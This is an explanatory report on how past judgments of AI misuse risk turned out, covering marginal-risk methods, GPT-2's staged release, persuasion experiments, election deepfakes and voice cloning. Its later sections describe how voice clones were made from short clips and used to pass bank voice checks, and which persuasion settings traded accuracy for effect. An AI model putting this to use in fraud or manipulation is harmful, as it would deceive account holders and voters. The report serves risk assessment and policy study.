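# Past Judgments of Which New AI Capabilities Add Misuse Risk, and How They Turned Out

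## What a judgment of marginal risk claims, and how to check it later

In AI policy, marginal risk is the extra harm that a new capability makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. When a company trains a model with a new ability that could be misused, such as writing convincing news stories, copying a voice from a recording or finding flaws in software, the company, outside researchers and sometimes governments have to judge how much harm it adds. Since 2016 they have made such judgments about generated text, cloned voices, phishing emails, images, code and biology. They have also judged the release of "open weights", meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall. Some judgments were alarms and others were reassurances, and many are now old enough to compare with what happened.

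Suppose a hardware shop starts selling a battery-powered bolt cutter, and somebody worries about bicycle theft. Thieves in the town already own hand cutters and hacksaws, and cyclists already use locks and park under cameras. These tools and defenses are the baseline. To measure uplift, a tester could give twenty volunteers the new cutter and twenty others a hand cutter, then compare how long the two groups take to cut a scrap lock. The marginal risk is the number of additional bicycles stolen because the shop sells the new tool. Uplift doesn't always predict marginal risk. If most thieves take unlocked bicycles, a cutter that works twice as fast will hardly change the number of thefts. But thefts may rise even if both groups took equally long, because the new cutter could be quiet and noise could be what held thieves back.

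Official usage is close to this. In its 2024 report on open weights, the US telecommunications agency NTIA counted as marginal only the risks that open weights add relative to other existing technologies, including hosted models, which users reach only through the developer's own service. The meaning of "uplift" is less settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses. The research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it to mean help to people attempting real-world harm. OpenAI has applied the word to differences between versions of a model. For misuse, the useful meaning is the measured gain in a person's ability to complete a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, when that person has the AI system.

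A claim that a model "adds little risk" is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker, because how much the model helps depends on what the attacker already has. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. A state program or a trained chemist already has most of the rungs, while a novice has few. A model supplies some rungs but not others. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges.

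### Six steps, and seven studies that mostly skipped some

The most widely used recipe for such a claim comes from a paper about open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, borrowed from threat modeling in computer security and set out six steps:

1. Threat identification. Name the misuse, how an attacker would carry it out, and who the attacker is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and budgets.
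2. Existing risk. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the models in question.
3. Existing defenses. List what already stands in the way, from spam filters to criminal law, and how well it works.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Show what the model adds to the risk, given those defenses. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk. A phishing email that existing filters catch, whoever wrote it, adds little.
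5. Ease of defending against the new risk. Ask what defenders could build or change in response, including with AI.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. State what the conclusion rests on, such as a forecast of how fast models will improve or how far the cost of running them will fall.

The first three steps build the baseline, and the fourth is the judgment itself. The last two are about the future, so they are the most open to being checked later. They are also easy to leave out, because a judgment can look finished without them.

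Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two misuses. They judged the marginal risk of open weights to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for altered sexual images of real people. They conceded that the method cannot cover risks nobody has thought of.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse against the six steps, choosing studies that discussed openness. Six of the seven were incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing (fraudulent email tailored to its recipient) described the threat clearly but did not examine whether email services' filters would stop the messages. Musser, writing on disinformation, showed that models cut the cost of producing text but left out the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that must escape moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues thought likely to be larger. Gopal and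 colleagues warned that untrained people could obtain pandemic pathogens but did not compare this risk with what the internet already offers. Seger and colleagues described malware only in broad terms and gave no evidence that open weights had contributed to an incident. Lakatos traced growing use of services for making intimate images but did not compare them with Photoshop or hosted models. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper on voice cloning came closest of the six to being complete, addressing every step at least partially.

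Only Thiel and colleagues, on child sexual abuse material, completed all six. Their starting point was that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of such material on the forums they studied. They traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights. They also reviewed the available defenses and said where each fell short.

When Kapoor and colleagues call a study's analysis incomplete, they mean that the study alone does not show that open weights increase the risk, not that its analysis is wrong. In policy debate, "nobody has shown an added risk" tends to turn into "the added risk is small". Later harm can refute the second claim, which is about the world, but not the first, which is about the state of the research. The gap in the research remains. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026),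 most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### The baseline decides much of the answer

An image generator that can produce a photograph of a named mayor accepting an envelope of cash adds a great deal compared with web search, which can only find pictures that exist. Compared with a photo editor, it adds much less for a professional, who could have faked the scene years ago, but quite a lot for everyone else, because they no longer need the skill or an afternoon to do the work. Compared with last year's image generator, it may add only slightly more realistic details, such as hands. All three answers are correct, so a company could cite whichever one suited it.

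*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also notes that for many AI risks, nobody has settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whose.

Developers have chosen different baselines for marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, an industry body's 2025 survey of its own members' safety policies, found that Anthropic measured the risk of a model without safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft's comparison included whatever open weights were currently available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organizations with published frameworks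 took competitors' models into account in some way. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reasons that if other models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

A baseline that moves with every release has an arithmetical problem. Write R₀ for the level of harm before any AI system and Rₙ for the level after the nth release. A fixed baseline compares Rₙ with R₀. A moving one compares Rₙ only with Rₙ₋₁, the level just before the release. The small comparisons add up to the large one:

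(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

If companies approve any release that raises the existing level of harm by 5 percent or less, fifteen approved releases can double the harm (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same outcome, in which each model seems safe but the total risk is unacceptable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can shrink each increase by dividing the same progress into smaller releases, and that ten companies that each add 1 percent in a month together add about 10 percent.

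Still, there are reasons to use a moving baseline. A fixed 2023 standard ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI, and the Forum points out that it could put careful developers at a disadvantage while careless ones carry on. OpenAI's framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, also says that once another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less harm. Williams and colleagues reply that the total risk stays level only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. They doubt that the first two conditions hold and think the third is unlikely.

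Other industries use relative standards too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a European transport rule under which a new system may be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Such a rule gets stricter as transport gets safer, but it gets looser where each release can leave the world somewhat more dangerous. Aviation also has an absolute limit. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds that are not based on a stated probability of harm.

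### Five verdicts

A fair check holds a judgment to the system, the attacker and the baseline that its makers had in mind. "This model adds little to last year's" can be true in a year when the total risk is far above its 2023 level. With that proviso, five verdicts cover the cases:

- Held up: later evidence supports the judgment.
- Overtaken: the judgment was right for the system it described but false for that system's successors.
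- Wrong when made: evidence available at the time, or the same system's later record, contradicts it.
- False alarm: the harm that a warning predicted did not arrive at the predicted scale or time.
- Undecided: the available evidence cannot settle the matter.

Telling "overtaken" from "wrong when made" takes the most care. Suppose the shop assures the town that its cutter is harmless because it cannot get through hardened steel. If next year's cutter can, the assurance was overtaken, and the lesson is to repeat the test with each new model. If buyers were cutting hardened steel with the original cutter within a month, the assurance was wrong when made, and the fault lies in the test. A warning without a date or a size can never be shown to be a false alarm, so many vague warnings end up undecided.

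### What counts as evidence of the outcome

Experiments measure uplift directly. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological attacks. Without the public-tools group for comparison, the high ratings would have suggested a much broader danger.

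Results from such trials become outdated quickly, and the trials can miss rare successes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in control groups may secretly use AI, that ordinary users' skill with AI keeps changing, and that a single study's results apply only to the configuration it tested. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the treatment group to detect a success that occurs about 1 percent of the time. Even with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one success is only about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A null result in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that AI adds little risk from rare, determined attackers.

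Incident reports can show that a misuse happened, which experiments cannot, but they give little information about how often it happens. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended adverse event reporting for AI because even well-designed safety policies do not prevent all harm. Crime statistics can show whether losses from a type of fraud rose after a new tool appeared, but a rise may have several causes, and the statistics generally classify offenses by what the criminal did rather than the tools used. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses both historical frequencies and incident reports to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add.

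Developers' threat reports, in which a company describes abuse it caught on its own service, are often the only direct proof that criminals used a particular model. These reports cover hosted models, and the company chooses which cases to publish. A developer of open weights does not normally see what people do with them, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, so a lack of reported abuse means much less for open-weight models.

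### Limits of hindsight

Any collection of past judgments overrepresents famous ones. People remember a model that a company withheld amid headlines, or a reassurance that proved wrong within a year. Developers have released hundreds of models since 2019, most of them without a public argument about misuse, and nobody goes back to check the judgments behind those releases. The share of well-known judgments that failed is therefore not an error rate for judgments in general.

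Harm may also be absent because a warning worked. If the town hears about the new bolt cutter and every cyclist buys a better lock, thefts stay flat and the warning looks mistaken. No one can tell this from a false alarm by looking at theft figures alone. It helps to check whether defenses changed after the warning, and whether places that ignored the warning also avoided harm.

Finally, victims often cannot tell that AI was involved. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email cannot see what tool wrote it. Victims can also wrongly assume that AI was involved, as when the target of an ordinary impostor on a bad phone line thinks the voice was a clone. Specialists have the same trouble. Kapoor and colleagues found dark-web advertisements for tools that supposedly automated the search for software flaws, but could not establish whether the tools used open weights. Counts of "AI-enabled"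 crime can therefore be too low or too high, and a low count is poor evidence that a reassurance was correct.

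## GPT-2 and the fear of machine-written disinformation

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a small AI lab, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and GPT-2 had learned to do this from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing emails. Disinformation campaigns already paid people to write, and OpenAI expected machines to add to the risk by making the writing cheaper.

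OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right and that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

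In May OpenAI replaced the refusal with what it called a staged release. It had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The smallest, with 124 million, had been public since February. OpenAI released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The delays gave OpenAI and its partners time to study each size before the next release, and the public time to become more skeptical of what they read.

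### What nine months of testing found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's output. They gave the three larger versions the opening of a real New York Times article, had each continue it 20 times, and kept the three or four most readable attempts. According to OpenAI's full report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 percent of the time. The two larger models scored about 75 percent, statistically similar to real Times articles.

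Because people had picked the samples, that result applied to a propagandist with a human editor. In a follow-up, a script screened the samples, and readers' credibility scores out of 10 rose with model size, from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

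When OpenAI released the full model in November, it cited the small gap between the last two scores as a reason. The gap looked minor because the baseline had moved. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355 million parameter model, but 0.65 points of that gain had already become public in August. The scores also measured only whether a story seemed credible, not whether it changed anyone's opinion or whether anyone would come across it outside a survey.

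Researchers at a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The copies produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch, but the detector almost never flagged human writing by mistake. The researchers concluded that if it flagged even 1 or 2 percent of the posts from a network of accounts, an investigator would have grounds for suspicion.

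OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use without other evidence. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a site are machine-written, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time about both human and machine text will catch 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so people will have written about five of every six flagged posts.

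OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It divided potential attackers into unskilled people with few resources, people with moderate programming skills who might build spam tools, and highly skilled groups such as state agencies. It monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but they showed little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code for an attack. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

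That was accurate, but it covered less than it seemed to. Solaiman and colleagues thought state-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive, and acknowledged that such groups are very hard to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI released the full model that same day, so it could not yet have observed how outsiders used it.

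### The critics, and the defense of a precedent

From the start, many machine-learning researchers thought the alarm was excessive. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, a technology news site, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing the work, and Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model inflated its importance and let the company "talk about saving the world". The Next Web quoted another researcher who complained that journalists had seen the large model and researchers had not. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision to withhold the model. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, they valued it as a start on publication norms "even if this particular work was not especially risky".

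Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing that a virus exists does not protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Zhang argued that society had survived three decades of Photoshop for that reason, and that publicity would also make people harder to fool with generated text. Zhang also concluded that none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious user to use directly. In OpenAI's showcase story about a herd of unicorns, for example, the animals had a distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, objected that fake media had never been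 so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Others doubted that withholding the model could work. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model as a student at Brown University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that secrecy delayed countermeasures more than it delayed copying, because the best detectors of such text were models of the same kind. Chip Huyen of Nvidia thought a staged release would not help much because the work was so easy to replicate, but saw some value in the precedent.

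OpenAI's defense was largely about that precedent. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". The company also expected the problems with large models to grow over time. It kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, to complete a test case. With this defense, OpenAI conceded much of the critics' point about GPT-2. A rehearsal can be worthwhile even if the withheld model is fairly harmless, but many people had understood OpenAI to be warning about the model itself.

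Clark revisited the decision in a 2024 essay, which Willison (2024) excerpted in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark compared the decision to a trade in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

### Persuasion, measured against ordinary campaigning

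The prediction that later models would be more capable came true quickly. OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in 2020 and gave CSET access to test it. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) covered six tasks, from producing many short messages on a theme to rewriting news articles with a slant. GPT-3 needed little human help to write varied posts denying climate change, and it did better when a person wrote the prompts and chose among the results. In a survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. However, the doubling is a relative figure, and the survey measured opinions just after reading. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers also stressed that no existing system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization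 behind the 2016 election disinformation campaign.

Marginal risk depends on whether a model persuades people better than the ads and canvassers that campaigns already use. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in two survey experiments with 10,417 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In the first, participants either chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment used a newer Claude model, three issues and campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds, and again the chatbot had no advantage.

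That result held for less than a year. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On the tuition question, conversations with the models raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with about 6 for a campaign ad, although the ad figure came from the 2025 study and the researchers adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. Besides better models, the change may reflect how much argument participants read. The typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation in the earlier experiments and more than 600 in the later ones.

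Conversation seems to make models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A chat with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and more than a third of the chat's effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the "microtargeting" that many had warned about, added less than one percentage point. Packing the conversation with factual claims added more, but the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. With extra training for persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop matched a version of GPT-4o, so people can use models this persuasive outside services that a developer can monitor.

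In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act as well as change their stated opinions. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, after a conversation of about seven minutes. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two studies, people whom a model had tried to persuade were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A chatbot may therefore be more useful to a political operation for mobilizing supporters than for converting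 opponents.

These experiments replaced a weaker kind of evidence. When OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion in 2024, it relied mainly on raters' opinions of how persuasive the messages were. Chen, Kalla and colleagues objected that such opinions rarely match the messages' measured effects. The Cornell credibility scores for GPT-2 have a similar weakness. The newer experiments are also limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because participants were paid to take part, and a campaign cannot count on millions of voters to spend seven minutes arguing with its software.

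### What happened in elections

The 2024 elections were the first large test after capable chatbots, image generators and voice cloning became widely available. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary. Biden won it anyway, as a write-in candidate. Broader counts found less AI deception than many people had feared. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found that half the cases in a worldwide collection involved no intent to deceive. They judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

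Covert campaigns did adopt the tools. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had shut down five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel in three months. Their uses of its models included writing and translating posts and comments, but OpenAI saw no meaningful gain in their audiences as a result. In May 2026, Google also reported that AI had not given influence operations any breakthrough capability. Developers' reports are incomplete, for the reasons given earlier, but a campaign that reached a mass audience would have to be visible somewhere, and platforms, journalists and rival companies were all looking for one.

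The big increase came in open campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 US campaigns. For the 2026 midterms, it had counted $137 million by October 11, spent on 220 videos made at least partly with AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The total reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and about 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). In September, the project had called its count an undercount. It looks for AI ads using news reports, disclaimers and telltale visuals, so it misses uses that nobody notices.

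Those figures measure what campaigns paid to show the ads, and the campaigns would presumably have spent most of that money on other ads if AI had not existed. The figures also include videos in which AI only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Other videos were plainly deceptive in form. In the Texas Senate race, an ad from the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an artificial version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm made a video in which a realistic fake Talarico recited posts that the real one had written years earlier, and the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner, as described in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

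More than 70 percent of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI. But viewers could generally find out who was attacking whom, which the Russian operation of 2016 had concealed. The Texas Tribune (2026) described the new ads as a continuation of older edited clips and images taken out of context, with AI as a faster and more accessible tool. Their effect on votes is unclear. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence even viewers who recognize that a video is AI-generated, and that some voters may stop believing anything. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* instead cited growing evidence that such ads can backfire, because Americans distrust AI.

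### Why cheap text changed less than expected

The usual explanation is that writing was only a small part of a disinformation campaign's cost. A covert campaign with a budget of $100,000 might spend $10,000 on writers and the rest on accounts that look real, replacements for accounts that platforms delete, and advertising. A model that writes for free would cut that budget by a tenth. The campaign could also produce ten times as many posts, but it would need ten times as many readers to notice them, which the model does not provide.

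Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that in ordinary politics a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to pay attention, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They also judged that traditional methods were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more airtime but cannot easily get more people to talk to its chatbot. Reaching voters was also expensive in the 2026 midterms. By October, campaigns had spent an average of about $620,000 to promote each AI video that the Wesleyan project found, however little the video had cost to make.

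Defenses also target distribution. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that platforms catch abuse largely through signals other than the text, such as how many accounts share an internet address, how fast they post and whom they are connected to. Better prose does not hide these signals. After testing GPT-3, CSET likewise recommended targeting fake accounts and other infrastructure, since nobody can reliably tell who or what wrote a post.

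The argument about demand is harder to test. It is that people seek out claims that suit their beliefs, and that old rumors and crude edits meet this demand well enough that a better fake adds little. Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that most deceptive fakes had cheap substitutes supports this argument. The persuasion experiments fit it less well, because they show that a model can shift the opinions of people who initially disagree. But those people were paid to listen, so the experiments do not show whether they would have chosen to.

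The argument about distribution applies best to covert operators, who have to build an audience while hiding who they are. A national party that can afford television time does not have this problem. Distribution could also become much cheaper if the persuader is a product that people already use. The main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, and anyone who controlled what such a chatbot said about politics would reach its users at no extra cost. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors could gain control of AI systems that people rely on for political information. This is quite different from the misuse OpenAI described in 2019, in which outsiders flooded other companies' platforms with text.

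### Three verdicts

The warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm, though a carefully hedged one. No large disinformation campaign using the model has come to light. The staged release cannot explain this, because anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019. OpenAI's statement that month that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse held up, as did the critics' view that GPT-2 was too weak to be dangerous.

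The prediction about capability held up for language models as a class. The critics' reassurance that such text was not good enough to misuse no longer held after GPT-3, and the May 2025 finding that chatbots persuade no better than campaign ads no longer held for newer models later that year. The prediction of mass manipulation by machine-written text remains undecided. Covert operators have used the models for years without a visible breakthrough, but the most persuasive form, a long conversation, has had little testing outside paid surveys.

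Fears that deepfakes would swing elections did not come true in 2024. For 2026, the answer is not yet known. Fabricated video went from rare to a normal campaign expense within one election cycle, and nobody has yet measured how many votes it changed or how much it damaged voters' trust in genuine footage.

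## Voice cloning and impersonation fraud

Voice cloning software takes a recording of someone and produces new speech in the same voice. A thief using it may have to convince only one person, whereas a disinformation campaign needs a large audience. People have long accepted a familiar voice on the telephone as proof of who is calling, and since 2016 some banks have accepted a customer's voice in place of a password. The baseline for judging the software's added risk includes older frauds in which criminals mimicked executives, forged emails from them, and phoned grandparents while pretending to be a grandchild in trouble.

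### How a recording becomes a voice

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, described a cloning system that they had built at Google from three neural networks. The first, called the speaker encoder, turns a recording into a profile of the voice, which is a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it on 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people, with the task of telling whether two recordings came from the same person. To do this well, it had to give similar profiles to recordings of one person, whatever the words, and different profiles to different people. The usual measure of similarity between two profiles a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

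cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the profiles point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

The synthesizer then turns the profile and any written text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech should have at each pitch from moment to moment. A third network, the vocoder, converts that chart into sound. The networks are trained once, on recordings of thousands of strangers, so copying a new voice requires only a short clip and no retraining. The copies sound much more like the real speaker when the encoder has learned from more people. Listeners rated the similarity at 2.23 out of 5 when it had learned from about 1,200 people, and at 3.03 when it had learned from 18,000.

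The amount of audio needed to clone a voice fell quickly. One earlier system needed tens of minutes of transcribed speech to copy a new speaker. In 2017 the startup Lyrebird said its software would need as little as one minute, according to the security company Sophos. A year later Jia and colleagues used clips of about five seconds, with no transcript. The minimum has hardly changed since. As of October 2026, OpenAI asks customers for at least five seconds of actual speech and recommends 10 to 60 seconds. xAI accepts clips of up to 120 seconds.

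After 2018, voice cloning improved mainly in the quality of the copies. The Google system could not reproduce accents, and listeners rated its copies of new speakers between "moderately similar" and "very similar" to the originals on its cleaner set of recordings. In November 2024, a BBC reporter had an expert clone her voice from a radio interview. According to Vahl's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, her colleagues struggled to tell the clone from her real voice.

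### Lyrebird and Schneier in 2017

Lyrebird published an ethics statement alongside its demonstrations, and The Robot Report quoted it at length. The company acknowledged that its software could help people commit fraud, mislead diplomats and steal identities. It wrote that by releasing the software to everyone, "we want to ensure that there will be no such risks", because people would soon learn that anyone could copy a voice and would stop trusting recordings. Hugh Zhang later made much the same argument for releasing GPT-2.

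Lyrebird was more cautious in practice. In May 2017 its co-founder Jose Sotelo told the BBC that the technology had implications for banks' voice checks, and that this was one reason why "we have not published this to the public yet". The company was also considering a watermark to recognize its own output. Sotelo's concern about banks points to a weakness in the ethics statement. A person who has heard of cloning can hang up and call back, or ask a question that only the real caller could answer, but public awareness does not change how a bank's software compares voices.

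The security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the same demonstrations in *Forging Voice* (2017). Forged recordings had obvious uses, he wrote, "but I think the larger security risk will be real-time forgery". He asked readers to imagine an attacker on the telephone who could impersonate someone the victim knew, and added, "I don't think we're ready for this." The distinction is important because a live impersonator, unlike a recording, can respond to doubts, for example by inventing a reason when an employee asks why a payment is so urgent. Schneier did not say how large the harm would be or when it would come.

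### Google's safety check

Jia and colleagues also raised the risk of impersonation. They wrote that, to address it, they had verified that their system's voices "can easily be distinguished from real voices".

They tested this with software, not human listeners. They registered ten real speakers and a synthetic copy of each with a voice-recognition program, then tested whether it could match new clips to the right one of the 20 voices. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false matches are as common as missed ones, was 2.86 percent. The copies resembled the real speakers but resembled each other even more, so the program could separate the real voices from the synthetic ones.

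A bank could not repeat that test during a call, because it has no sample of the thief's copy to compare with the caller. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the bank's position, because the program had samples of only the real voices. At the setting where it matched about 5 percent of clips to the wrong person, it accepted about 95 percent of the copies as the person they imitated. The equal error rate for genuine recordings was below 1 percent, so a bank could have used a stricter setting and stopped more copies. Still, the reassurance was based on a comparison that favored the defender, and it did not cover a person listening over a telephone line.

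### "My voice is my password"

HSBC introduced voice checks in Britain in 2016, using a system that measured 100 characteristics of a customer's speech. Customers gave their account details and date of birth and then said, "My voice is my password." The bank's head of retail banking called this "the most secure form of password technology", according to ITPro's *HSBC to replace passwords with biometric banking*.

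In May 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his brother's voice, without any software. He succeeded on the eighth attempt, and could see balances and recent transactions but not withdraw money. The BBC also found that the bank's voice recognition system let a researcher keep trying after 20 deliberate failures in 12 minutes. HSBC said it would review the system's sensitivity. It also said voice checks had significantly reduced fraud and were more secure than PINs and passwords.

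Cloned voices later passed banks' voice checks too. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes how a reporter used a free cloning service to get into his own Lloyds Bank account in February 2023. The bank's website had told customers that "Your voice is like your fingerprint and unique to you". Lloyds replied that it had seen no case of a synthetic voice being used to defraud its customers. In November 2024 Vahl used a clone to get past the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. The calls came from the phone number registered to the accounts, so a thief would have needed the phone as well. Santander also said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice checks. Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, defended its system in almost the same words as Lloyds had.

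The banks were defending two claims. The first was that a voice is unique, so nobody else can use it. The second was that voice checks stop more thieves than PINs and security questions, whose answers criminals can often buy after a data breach. The tests are strong evidence against the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, because nobody ran the same attacks against accounts protected by security questions.

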